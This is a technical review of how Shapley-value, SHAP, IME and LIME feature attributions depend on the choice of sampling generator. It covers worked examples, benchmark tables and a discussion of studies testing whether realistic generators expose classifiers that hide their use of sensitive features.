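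They call these changes large and systematic, but the evidence is weaker for Kernel SHAP, the most common method. Their benchmark was the distance expected from random changes to a ranking, about 0.4. Applying the rules to Kernel SHAP moved its top three by about 0.10 less than the benchmark on average, while the changes under the other two ways of choosing kept sets exceeded it by about as much. None of the nine comparisons has a known answer, so they measure how much the rules change an explanation, not whether the rules improve it.

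### Explaining from existing records only

*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) presents SLISE, which avoids impossible inputs by using only stored records. Like LIME, SLISE fits a linear function and reports the coefficients, but it fits the function to these records and the model's outputs for them. The function must match the model's output exactly at the explained input. Among the functions that do, SLISE looks for one that matches the model's output within a chosen tolerance on as many records as possible, with a penalty on large coefficients. It ignores the records outside the tolerance, so the explanation also identifies the group of records it covers.

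For the model f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, enough records deviate from the diagonal to show that x₂ adds nothing, and a strict tolerance will give it a coefficient near zero. For the two sensors that always agree, the records can't determine the coefficients. Values of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1/2 and 1/2 all fit perfectly, and a penalty on the sum of their sizes is the same for each pair, so any ranking that the software reports is an artifact of the fitting procedure.

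In general, when an explanation relies on stored records and few of them resemble the applicant's, the fit has little data and can't be used to test how the model's output would change if one feature changed. Independent sampling could test this, though perhaps on an applicant who does not exist.

### The objection to both sampling rules

Kumar and colleagues go further and reject both sampling rules. Conditional sampling credits features the model ignores and is sensitive to duplicate columns, while independent sampling tests the model on inputs unlike its training data. Fixing these problems requires further assumptions, such as a causal account of how the features affect one another, which users rarely have. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor basis for measuring feature importance, regardless of the sampling rule.

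The dilemma is most serious for someone who wants a single score to serve every purpose. A developer who only wants to measure functional use can choose independent sampling and accept the unfamiliar inputs it produces. The impossibility result for the two sensors partly supports Kumar and colleagues, because it shows that no value function can remove the need to choose.

They also have objections that don't concern the generator. One is that Shapley values divide every prediction into separate shares, even when the features work only in combination. Consider the model x₁ · x₂, with independent features that each average zero. Fixing either feature alone leaves the average output at zero, and fixing the second changes it to the full product, so each feature gets half of the product. Both scores are therefore 1/2 at (10, 0.1) and at (0.1, 10). The generated inputs are realistic here, but the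 scores don't show how the two values differ.

Another objection is that people cannot tell from an attribution what to do to change a prediction. For the model x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the input −2 has an attribution of 4 − 1 = 3, which is its prediction minus the average prediction. The attribution is large and positive, yet raising x to −1 lowers the output from 4 to 1. An attribution compares a prediction with an average over the population, but a rejected applicant usually wants to compare it with a specific alternative.

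### Boolean counterexamples

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) test Shapley values against a criterion from logic. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at the explained input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva construct Boolean functions (yes/no inputs and outputs) in which irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones get zero. In some, an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.

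A lending rule with four yes/no features is enough to show the last of these. The lender approves anyone without an existing loan, and anyone with one who also has a steady job, a clean credit history and a guarantor. The applicant has a loan and meets all three conditions, so the output is 1. The three conditions together guarantee approval, and no smaller set of the applicant's values does, so the existing loan is irrelevant.

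To calculate its Shapley value, let all 16 combinations of features be equally likely. The average output depends on how many of the three conditions have already joined the kept set:

| Conditions already kept | v without the existing loan | v with the existing loan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loan is equally likely to be added after none, one, two or three of the conditions, so its attribution is the average of the last column, −17/64. The four attributions must add up to 1 − 9/16 = 28/64. That leaves 45/64 for the three conditions, or 15/64 each, so the irrelevant loan ranks first by absolute size.

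Huang and Marques-Silva assume this same uniform distribution, in which the features are independent and every combination can occur. Independent and conditional sampling are then equivalent, and no generated input is out of distribution. There are no unrealistic inputs for a better generator to correct, so these counterexamples concern a different dispute from the one about implausible houses.

A different population would change the numbers without removing the conflict. If a share q of applicants have existing loans and everything else stays the same, the loan's attribution becomes −(1 − q) · 17/32. The loan ranks first as long as q is below about 55 per cent, and its attribution reaches zero only when every applicant has a loan. A value function that equals 1 when the kept features guarantee the prediction and 0 when they don't would remove the conflict in this example. Each of the three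 conditions would then get 1/3, and the loan would get 0.

Whether −17/64 is an error depends on what the applicant asked. It is a poor answer to "what secured my approval?", since the loan made no difference to the outcome. But the model uses the loan, and having one makes approval harder for most combinations of the other features, so a negative score is correct as a description of that effect. The counterexamples prove that Shapley values don't measure sufficiency, and readers who assume that a highly ranked feature secured the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

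The logical criterion also depends on which inputs it covers. For the model that returns the first of the two sensors, only that sensor is relevant if the criterion covers every combination of readings. If it covers only combinations that occur, either reading guarantees the output, so the sensor the model ignores is also relevant.

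## How accurate a learned generator has to be

In the lending example we knew how common each kind of applicant was, so we could calculate every average exactly. With real data, a generator has to learn from a limited number of records which values of the removed features fit the kept ones, and it makes errors. The main practical objection to realistic sampling is that, although it keeps the explained model from extrapolating, it makes the attributions depend on a second model that may be wrong.

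Chen and colleagues (2022) put the objection in terms of bias, the error that remains however many samples a method draws. IME with independent sampling has no bias because stored records supply the distribution it needs, whereas estimates of conditional attributions are biased because conditional averages are hard to learn. But the value function that independent sampling estimates includes the model's outputs for mansions priced like small flats, and drawing more samples doesn't remove those outputs. The user has to choose between a good estimate of that quantity and a rough estimate of the conditional one. Whether the rough estimate is good enough depends on how the generator's errors affect the ranking.

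### From the generator to the ranking

Take the earlier model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, with a true correlation of 0.9 and the input (1, 1.5). Suppose the generator has learned a correlation of r instead. When x₂ is kept, it draws values of x₁ that average 1.5r, so v = 1.5r, and the Shapley formula gives

φ₁ = 1 − 0.75r and φ₂ = 0.75r

| Learned correlation | v with only x₂ kept | φ₁ | φ₂ | Generated x₁ values outside the range that holds 95% of real ones |
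|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent sampling) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 27% |
| 0.9 (the truth) | 1.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 5% |

A generator that has learned r = 0.5 ranks x₁ first, while the true distribution ranks x₂ first. The order changes at r = 2/3, so a generator that has learned r = 0.7 gets the ranking right even though its v is off by 0.3. The same generator would get the ranking wrong for the input (1, 1.2), where r has to exceed 0.83. The accuracy needed therefore depends on the input, and the closer two features are in the true ranking, the more accurate the generator has to be.

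The last column shows that the explained model still has to extrapolate when the generator is poor. With a learned correlation of 0.5, 43 per cent of the values the generator draws for x₁ are unusual for a record with x₂ = 1.5. Both the generator's error and the model's outputs on these unusual inputs then distort the attributions. All these errors are measured against conditional sampling's own target. A developer interested in functional use would prefer the first row.

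With more features, a positive error in v(S) raises the scores of the features in S and lowers the scores of the other features by the same total. The attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average output, so a correct total is not evidence of a good generator. Errors can also cancel. If v is too high by the same amount for every set of a given size, no attribution changes, because the error adds as much to a feature's score when that feature completes a set of that size as it subtracts when the feature is added to one.

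*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) splits the error in v into two parts. The first comes from averaging only K generated inputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, its average size is at most √(π / 2K), which is about 0.08 for 250 inputs and 0.04 for 1,000. The second comes from the difference between the generator's distribution and the true one. Drawing more inputs doesn't reduce this second part, so attributions can be wrong even when they hardly change from run to run. With the generator that has a correlation of 0.5, for example, the estimate of v would still be 0.75 instead of 1.35 after a million draws.

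Explanations are least reliable for applicants with unusual records, even if the generator is accurate on average. In the example, the error in v is 0.4 times x₂, so it grows from 0.2 at x₂ = 0.5 to 0.8 at x₂ = 2. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, also found that every estimation method in the study gave less precise conditional attributions for records at the outer edge of the training data.

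### Generators that can fill in any set of features

Conditional sampling needs a generator that accepts any set of kept features and draws the rest to match. The simplest one assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. It estimates the features' means μ and covariances Σ from the training records, and standard formulas then give the distribution of the removed features R for any kept set S. Its mean is

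μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where Σ_RS holds the covariances between removed and kept features, and Σ_SS those among the kept ones. For two features with mean 0 and variance 1, this reduces to the correlation times the kept value, as in the example above. Fitting takes almost no time and serves every kept set. The method fails when the data are not normal. Incomes, for example, have a long upper tail, and a normal distribution fitted to them may generate negative incomes.

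A Gaussian copula avoids that problem. It draws normal scores and converts them back, as in the limited shuffle of Borgonovo and colleagues, so the generated values stay within the recorded range. But it still captures only the relationships between features that correlations describe. If one feature is the square of another that is symmetric around zero, their correlation is zero for both the original values and the normal scores, so both methods treat the two features as independent. Neither method handles categories such as occupation unless the user first recodes them as numbers.

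Aas, Jullum and Løland, who proposed the copula for this purpose, also proposed drawing removed features from similar records. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The method measures how far each training record is from the explained input on the kept features, using a distance that allows for their correlations. It gives each record a weight that decreases with distance, following a bell curve. It then fills in the removed features from the records with the largest weights, up to a chosen share of the total weight such as 95 per cent, and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs.

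How well this works depends on the width of the bell curve. In the earlier table of four houses, if we keep the size of 300 square metres and remove the price, a standard deviation of 60 square metres gives the house of 280 square metres about 99 per cent of the weight, so v depends almost entirely on one record. A standard deviation of 200 gives that house 37 per cent, and the rest goes to the three small homes, whose prices are unrealistic for a large house. More records would solve the problem when one feature is kept, but would help much less when many are kept.

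Another way to choose similar records is to group them with conditional inference trees. For each kept set, a tree splits the training records by the kept features, using statistical tests to decide where to split. The generator then draws the removed values from the records in the same group as the explained input. These groups may be too coarse. In the two-feature example, if a tree only separated high from low x₂, x₁ would be averaged over the whole upper half, giving v = 0.72 and putting x₁ first. With four equal groups, v rises to 1.14 and x₂ correctly comes first. The trees can handle categorical features, but each kept set needs its own tree, and 14 features have 16,382 kept sets, excluding the empty and full ones.

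A variational autoencoder can handle every set of kept features with one model. Its encoder, a neural network, compresses a record into a few hidden numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into a record. The encoder gives a distribution over the hidden numbers, so repeated draws produce different records. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* adds a second encoder that receives only the kept features and is trained to give nearly the same distribution as the first, which receives the whole record. To fill in a record, the generator draws hidden numbers from the second encoder's distribution and decodes them. The generator makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but its accuracy depends on settings the user has to tune, such as how many hidden numbers to use.

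### Generators that only produce whole records

One of the generators that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested is an autoencoder with Monte Carlo dropout. It encodes the explained record once and decodes it many times, switching off a different random selection of the decoder's units each time. This produces the variations on the record that LIME needs. Like the other generators they tested, it doesn't take a set of kept features as input.

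When an autoencoder generates the inputs for SHAP, its encoder sees the whole record, including the features that SHAP is supposed to remove, so the generated values for those features stay close to the real ones. If the generated records centre on the explained one, a linear model's attributions are all close to zero, because they depend on how far each value is from its generated average. Any remaining attribution reflects the autoencoder's error in reproducing that feature. The attributions compare the prediction with outputs for near copies of the same record instead of with the population average, even though the generated records may look perfectly realistic.

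A radial basis function network uses bell-shaped units, each covering one region of the data. After training, the generator samples from the normal distributions these units define. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used it to sample from the distribution of the data as a whole. A mixture of normal distributions can be conditioned on any set of kept features, but their software doesn't offer this. Normal distributions also scatter values around any exact rule, so a generated body mass index would not quite match the generated height and weight.

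The third generator, a tree ensemble, walks down a randomly chosen tree and sets the value of each feature it meets at a split. At the end of the branch, it draws the remaining features independently from the training records there, which assumes that the splits have already captured how the features depend on one another. That assumption fails when the branches are short. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and a tree splits the records once, at the median of the first feature, and draws both features independently on each side. The generated records have a correlation of only 0.57. Splitting the records into four equal groups by the first feature raises it to 0.77.

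A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Saito and colleagues (2020) used CT-GAN, a version for tables, to supply LIME with more realistic records. Generative adversarial networks can leave out rare kinds of record altogether, because the first network can get its records classified as real by producing only common kinds.

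A user could make any of these generators conditional by generating many records and discarding those that don't match the kept values. This soon becomes impractical as the number of kept values grows. If each of six unrelated features matches in one generated record in ten, all six match in only one record in a million.

### Predicting the average output directly

SHAP needs the generated records only to calculate an average output, and a regression can estimate that average without them. Among all predictions of the model's output from the kept features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error:

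v(S) = the number c that minimises E[ ( f(X) − c )² | X_S = x_S ]

A user can run the explained model on the training records, fit a regression that predicts the model's outputs from the features in S, and use the regression's prediction at the explained input as v(S). The retraining in the 2009 forerunner of IME fitted models to the recorded outcomes instead.

The explained model then runs only on real records, so it never has to extrapolate. The regression can still be wrong, however. In the two-feature example, it should estimate that x₁ rises by 0.9 for each unit of x₂. If the penalty on its coefficients is too strong, the estimate might be 0.5, which gives the same wrong v of 0.75 as the poor generator.

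The user can fit a separate regression for each set of kept features or one surrogate for all the sets. A surrogate needs inputs of fixed length, so Olsen and colleagues copy each training record once per set, put zeros in place of the removed features, and add columns that mark which zeros are real values. A thousand records become 254,000 rows with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16. Users can avoid this growth by training a neural network on randomly chosen sets.

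*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* compares a surrogate network with the autoencoder. It scores each by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S) on held-out records, averaged over kept sets. This score has two parts:

score = squared error of the estimated v + variation in the output that the kept features leave open

The second part is the same for every method, so a lower score means a better estimate of v. When f = x₁ and x₂ is kept, the second part is 0.19. A generator that has learned a correlation of 0.5 scores 0.35, and independent sampling scores 1.

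Usually nobody knows the second part. The data on drug use are an exception, because the researchers could calculate v from matching records.

| Method | Score on drug data | Amount above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Surrogate network | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |
| Matching records | 0.0436 | 0 |

The autoencoder removed only about half of the error that independent sampling makes in estimating the conditional average. Its typical error was about 0.1 in predicted probability, compared with 0.02 for the surrogate. The surrogate was also more accurate on the three other data sets, varied less when retrained, and needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model. The comparison favours the surrogate because it is trained to minimise the score used to compare the two methods, though on different records.

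Regression has drawbacks too. It must be refitted for each new model, whereas a generator fitted once can help explain every model trained on the same data. It also returns only a number, so the user has no generated houses to check for absurdities.

### What a tabular foundation model adds

In a 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues tested all these approaches on simulated data with 8 normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true conditional attributions. Methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. Generators without such an assumption came next when correlations were low or moderate, and separate regressions improved as correlations rose. Independent sampling was often the worst at high correlations. It did relatively better with 100 training records than with 1,000, because the other methods had too little data to learn from.

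Separate regressions worked best when they resembled the explained model, for example when both were random forests. They were also fast once trained. In one test, a flexible regression took less than two minutes to train and then explained 250 predictions in half a second. The normal generator took 37 minutes, mostly because it ran the explained model nearly 16 million times. Neural networks were too slow to train separately for every kept set.

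Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, remove that obstacle with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a new data set's training records as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training, so switching to another kept set only requires giving it different columns. Olsen and Christensen tested several versions of TabPFN against the earlier methods on a simulation and five real data sets, reusing the same records and explained models. The table gives the score described above, with the best TabPFN version in each column.

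| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Similar records | 1.540 | – | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
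| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.135 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN, surrogate | 1.163 | 1.175 | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.031 |

Separate TabPFN has the lowest score in the first three columns, where the explained models respond smoothly to their inputs, but the margins are small. On the diabetes data, separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds, while TabPFN scored 0.125 in about 13 minutes. On the abalone data with 8 features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder almost 12 hours. Projection pursuit, which adds up curves fitted to weighted combinations of the features, scored 1.185 on the same data in under 4 minutes.

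The abstract describes TabPFN as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. This is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where the explained model was a random forest. The unknown part of the score is the same for all methods, so the gap of 0.058 between TabPFN and separate forests is entirely error in v. This means TabPFN's typical error was at least 0.24 points on a quality scale from 0 to 10. Independent sampling's was at least 0.27, so TabPFN, though a powerful regression, removed little of the error on this data set. The first released version of TabPFN, trained only on artificial data, scored 0.144 at best, practically the same as independent sampling.

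TabPFN's speed is a stronger argument for using it. On the census data, its fastest version needed about 11 hours to score 0.029, while separate boosted trees needed 35 days to score 0.026. The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors. One TabPFN version had also trained on real data, possibly including some of these data sets. That probably doesn't explain the result, because versions trained only on artificial data scored about the same on the abalone and diabetes data.

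In the simulation, which mixed curved effects with interactions, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, both with separate fits and as a surrogate. Generators that assumed a normal distribution were more accurate, but the simulated data were normally distributed. When Olsen and Christensen changed the distribution, those generators became much less accurate.

The surrogate versions of TabPFN did worse than the separate ones. The simplest surrogate version gave TabPFN the full training records and marked the removed features as missing in the record to explain. It scored at least 0.4 on the diabetes data, about twice as badly as independent sampling. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because the artificial data TabPFN was trained on contained few cases with whole columns missing.

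Adding training records with the same features missing helped a great deal, but TabPFN accepts at most 50,000 records by default, and these have to cover every set of kept features. That leaves about 400 records per set with 7 features and only three with 14. Using a different collection of records for each size of set gave TabPFN more examples of each pattern and improved the results further. That version beat every earlier method on both abalone tests, so the surrogate approach is workable when there are few features. A higher record limit may help when there are more, although longer inputs also slow TabPFN down.

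No method in the table is best on all five data sets. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) drew a similar conclusion from the 2023 comparison and chose a combination of trees and sampling as a baseline in *shapiq*, their software package for Shapley values and interactions. Users who accept such a default still need to test it on their own data.

### Checking a generator before trusting it

One test is to train a classifier to tell generated inputs from real ones. The user takes held-out records, keeps a random set of features in each, fills in the rest with the generator, and mixes the results with other real records. The user then trains the classifier on part of this mixture and tests it on the rest. If the classifier is right about half the time, the test has detected no difference between generated and real inputs.

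The classifier must be given the same spliced inputs as the explained model, not the generator's raw output. Otherwise a background set of real house sales would pass the test perfectly, even though splicing those sales would produce mansions at the price of small flats.

Even on the right inputs, the test can miss errors that matter. In the two-feature example, the generator with a correlation of 0.5 reverses the ranking at (1, 1.5), yet the best possible classifier could recognise it only about 69 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on a few hundred records may do worse. Pooling all the kept sets can also hide a serious fault in a few of them, so it is better to test sets of different sizes separately.

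A generator can also pass a test of realism by memorising its training data. If it has stored the record of the only 35-year-old applicant, it can fill in the rest of that record when SHAP keeps his age, as RelShap did when it traced source records. The result looks real because it is a real applicant's record. Testing the generator on people who were not in its training data reveals the memorisation.

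A classifier may, however, detect differences in features that have no effect on the explained model's output. The score in the tables above avoids this by measuring only errors in the average output. The user calculates it for the generator and for independent sampling on the same held-out records. If the generator doesn't score clearly lower than independent sampling, it has learned little that matters for this model. Even a generator with a clearly lower score may still be inaccurate. For example, a user who saw 0.35 for the generator and 1 for independent sampling would not know that 0.19 was possible.

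The score also measures error in v, not in the attributions calculated from it. Even when the score is low, errors in v may change the order of two features with similar attributions, though they may also cancel out. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, the error in v and the error in the attributions rose and fell together, but not perfectly. Because the score is an average, the user should also calculate it separately for unusual records, where they found the attributions least precise.

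Users can check whether the ranking is stable by training the generator several times from different random starts, then trying another type of generator. If a different feature ranks first, the original feature's lead was smaller than the generator's error. Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence, because a generator that assumes a normal distribution and one that uses a copula can both miss the same curved relationship. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone using Shapley values report how they removed features, which distribution they drew from and how they estimated the values. If the generator was learned, readers also need its score on held-out data, with the score for independent sampling as a comparison.

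## Whether realistic sampling finds the feature a model is known to use

Even when a generator scores well on held-out records, the explanation can rank the wrong feature first. To check the ranking, researchers need to know beforehand which features the model relies on. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja built models for which they knew this, and used them to compare the ordinary sampling of LIME, SHAP and IME with three learned generators: an autoencoder, a radial basis function network and a tree ensemble. They call the versions that use learned generators gLIME, gSHAP and gIME.

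### One right answer for every record

The test model used only a sensitive feature on real data, but on unrealistic inputs its output followed an unrelated column, such as one of random 0s and 1s. The sensitive feature was race for the COMPAS defendants, gender for German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, 25 features), and the percentage of white residents for Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities, 100 features).

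They held back a tenth of each data set, explained every record in that tenth, and noted which feature had the largest absolute attribution. The table gives the share of records for which this was the sensitive feature.

| Method and generator | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, autoencoder | 68% | 0% | 5% |
| LIME, radial basis function network | 100% | 100% | 0% |
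| LIME, tree ensemble | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SHAP, k-means centres | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP, autoencoder | 45% | 19% | 11.5% |
| SHAP, radial basis function network | 84% | 17% | 0% |
| SHAP, tree ensemble, whole population | 93% | 28% | 23.5% |
| SHAP, tree ensemble, near the explained input | 80% | 30% | 64.5% |
| IME, ordinary sampling | 77% | 67% | 7.5% |
| IME, autoencoder | 51% | 25% | 28% |
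| IME, tree ensemble | 77% | 60% | 0% |

LIME gained the most from sampling with the tree ensemble. On COMPAS and German Credit, it always ranked the sensitive feature first with these samples, but never with noise. SHAP ranked the feature first much more often on COMPAS, but still in less than a third of cases on German Credit. IME did not improve on any of the three data sets.

A jump from 0 to 100 per cent doesn't mean that the tree ensemble's records are perfect. Let s be the share of generated inputs that the test model treats as unrealistic, and suppose s is the same whatever the values of race, r, and the unrelated column, u. The average output is then

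(1 − s) · r + s · u

LIME's linear function has a coefficient of 1 − s for race and s for the random column, so race ranks first when s is below one half. A generator that lowered s from 55 to 45 per cent would move race from second place to first for every defendant. Roughly the same condition applies to SHAP and IME on COMPAS, because race and the random column each split the records about in half.

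Adding a second unrelated column loosens the condition. If the two columns share the credit equally, race stays first until s reaches two thirds. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested this version, and on Communities and Crime the share of cases in which ordinary IME ranked race first rose from 7.5 to 56.5 per cent. IME's sampling and the feature the model was meant to use on real data were both unchanged, so the percentages depend on what competes with the sensitive feature as well as on the generator.

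One proposal is to generate SHAP's background set near the explained input, which should make splices less odd. In the SHAP rows, this helped a lot on Communities and Crime, made almost no difference on German Credit and made results worse on COMPAS.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute LIME's failure on Communities and Crime to relationships between the features. Many columns are shares of one total, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents, and the shares must add up to 100 per cent. A generator might produce a community whose shares add up to 104 per cent. Each value would look normal, but no such community can exist, and a model can detect the mismatch. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think a generator is unlikely to learn such strict relationships, though they did not test this explanation separately.

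### The same generator on both sides

For the table above, they fitted the test model using samples from each method's ordinary sampling, not from the learned generators. When they used the autoencoder's samples to fit the model instead, LIME with its plain noise ranked race first for 99.7 per cent of the COMPAS records, up from 0. The noise was as unrealistic as before, so ranking race first for a high share of records doesn't prove that a generator is realistic.

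In a stricter comparison, the explanation method used the same generator that they had in view when fitting the test model. With the tree ensemble, the results were:

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME | 75% | 64% | 0% |

LIME kept its gains on two data sets, while SHAP lost nearly all of its gains. This fits the view that whole generated records can be mistaken for real ones but spliced records cannot. However, IME also splices records and still performed well on COMPAS and German Credit, so splicing can't be the only cause. The radial basis function network did badly in the same comparison, with LIME's share falling from 100 per cent to 0 on both COMPAS and German Credit.

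The paper's general claims are stronger than these results. According to the abstract, better sampling prevents a model from hiding its use of a sensitive feature. The results support this for LIME with the tree ensemble on two of the three data sets. For SHAP, they support it only where the test model was not prepared for the new generator, and then mostly on COMPAS.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also call IME the most robust of the three methods. This is true of the unmodified methods on COMPAS and German Credit, but on Communities and Crime, IME put the sensitive feature first for 7.5 per cent of records, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary SHAP. With the tree ensemble, LIME beat IME on COMPAS and German Credit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeat their claims for better sampling and for IME in the 2022 journal version, which adds simulated data with ten highly correlated features.

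They also argue that an inspector would need only a few correctly explained records to become suspicious. Twenty per cent of the COMPAS test records is more than 120 people, which may be enough. With a share of 0, the inspector gets no warning. A method that is right for one record in five is also of little use to someone who wants a particular prediction explained. The inspector would also have to know how often the method puts race first for a model that never uses it.

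### How often the known answer was true

In a second round of COMPAS tests, the test model did not always use race, even on real records. In the stricter SHAP test, it used race for only 43 per cent of them. For the others, the output followed the unrelated column, so ranking race first would have misdescribed the prediction. SHAP ranked race first for 42 per cent of the records where the model did use race, compared with 21 per cent of all records.

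The low share is therefore partly the result of a good generator. If the generated inputs were exactly like real ones, any test model would give the same mixture of outputs on both, and no single feature would be the right one for the real records. The stricter comparison can expose a poor generator, but it is unclear what score an excellent one should get.

The easier comparison has the opposite fault, because the study's main measure counts putting race first as a success even for records where the model did not use race. In the second round, SHAP with the tree ensemble put race first for 92 per cent of records, although the model used race on only 80 per cent. Combining these figures with how often SHAP put race first when the model used it shows that SHAP also put race first for about 63 per cent of the records where the model did not use it. IME's 77 per cent on COMPAS may include similar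 cases, since the model in the second IME test used race on 72 per cent of records.

The result also depends on how readily the test model treats an input as unrealistic. Across versions of the stricter SHAP test in which the model used race on 31 to 62 per cent of records, the share of records with race ranked first ranged from 4 to 71 per cent. Chance also played a part, as ordinary SHAP on COMPAS scored 43 per cent in the first round and 22 per cent in the second, with the same design. Small differences in the first table could easily disappear in another run.

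### A plot that missed the autoencoder's faults

In the COMPAS plot described earlier, the autoencoder generated inputs for SHAP that resembled the real records better than inputs built from k-means centres did. Yet SHAP ranked race first about as often with the autoencoder (45 per cent) as with k-means (43 per cent). For IME, the autoencoder reduced how often race ranked first from 77 to 51 per cent.

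One reason is that a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the record. This plot used principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the data vary most. When generated records break a rule that real records follow, the difference usually lies in a direction in which real data hardly vary. In Communities and Crime, the population shares have the same sum for every real community, so that sum has no variance and would be among the last directions plotted. A generator whose shares add up to anything between 90 and 110 per cent could therefore cover the plotted area perfectly, although a model that uses every column could still detect the wrong totals.

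Samples can also lie close to the data because they hardly differ from the explained record. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) requires LIME's inputs to resemble real data, stay near the explained input and be diverse. It points out that a generator could meet the first two requirements by returning the explained input unchanged. The autoencoder decodes one record many times, so its samples may be too similar to that record.

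Too little diversity can reverse a SHAP or IME ranking, because these methods multiply each coefficient in the formula above by the distance between the explained value and its generated average. Suppose the autoencoder copies the defendant's race in 95 per cent of its records but can't reproduce the random column, which takes either value half the time. The attributions of race and the random column are then in the proportion

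(1 − s) · 0.05 to s · 0.5

and the random column ranks first once s exceeds 9 per cent. Nearly all the inputs could pass for real and the wrong feature would still win. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja did not check for this. They suspect that they chose the autoencoder's settings badly, and the two explanations are compatible, since the settings affect how much the decoded records vary.

### Fewer draws for IME, and small changes on ordinary models

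They also tested whether the tree ensemble makes IME faster. They explained four ordinary classifiers (naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network) on each of the three data sets, and counted the draws IME needed to reach a set precision. The tree ensemble reduced the number of draws by between 28 and 51 per cent in eleven of the twelve cases. In the twelfth, a neural network on German Credit, IME needed almost no draws with either generator.

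| Data set and model | Draws, ordinary | Draws, tree ensemble | Saving | Error, ordinary | Error, tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, random forest | 45,372 | 26,960 | 41% | 0.0049 | 0.0221 |
| German Credit, random forest | 92,478 | 66,639 | 28% | 0.0046 | 0.0141 |
| Communities and Crime, neural network | 144,183 | 70,020 | 51% | 0.0012 | 0.0061 |

In those eleven cases, the error was 1.4 to 5.3 times as large with the tree ensemble, but it never exceeded about 0.02, which many users would accept. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja add that the comparison favours ordinary sampling because they used it to calculate the reference attributions. Some of the measured error is therefore the difference between two value functions, which more draws would not remove.

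Needing fewer draws is not evidence that the generated inputs are better. The number of draws IME needs is proportional to the variance of the output differences it averages, and replacement values close to the explained ones change the output less. If a generator returned the explained record itself, IME would need hardly any draws, but every attribution would be zero.

They compared attributions from the original and modified methods to see how much the learned generators change explanations in ordinary use. They used the same four types of classifier on COMPAS and two other data sets, and averaged the absolute change per feature. The largest average change for LIME was 0.20, for a random forest on COMPAS with the autoencoder. For SHAP and IME, the average change was mostly below 0.04, which they called almost negligible.

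Whether such a change is negligible depends on the size of the attributions. The Ionosphere data set has 34 features. If the model returns a probability and the attributions all have the same sign, their average size can't exceed about 0.03, because their sizes add up to at most 1. The average changes in SHAP attributions on Ionosphere were between 0.008 and 0.026. Nobody knows the right attributions for these classifiers, so the comparison can measure how much an explanation changes but not whether it improves.

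### Where LIME draws its records

LIME's answer depends on where its generated records lie as well as on how realistic they are. LIME describes the model near the explained input, so it needs records from that area. The version of LIME examined in the LEMON paper draws records around the average of the training data and relies on distance weights to make the explanation local. LEMON, a variant of LIME, draws records directly inside the chosen neighbourhood.

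Relying on weights works less well as the number of features grows. If each feature is normal with variance 1 and the explained input is exactly at the average, the most favourable position, 39 per cent of the drawn records lie within a distance of 1 when there are two features, but only about one in 5,800 does when there are ten. The regression then depends on a handful of nearby records or on distant ones with tiny weights.

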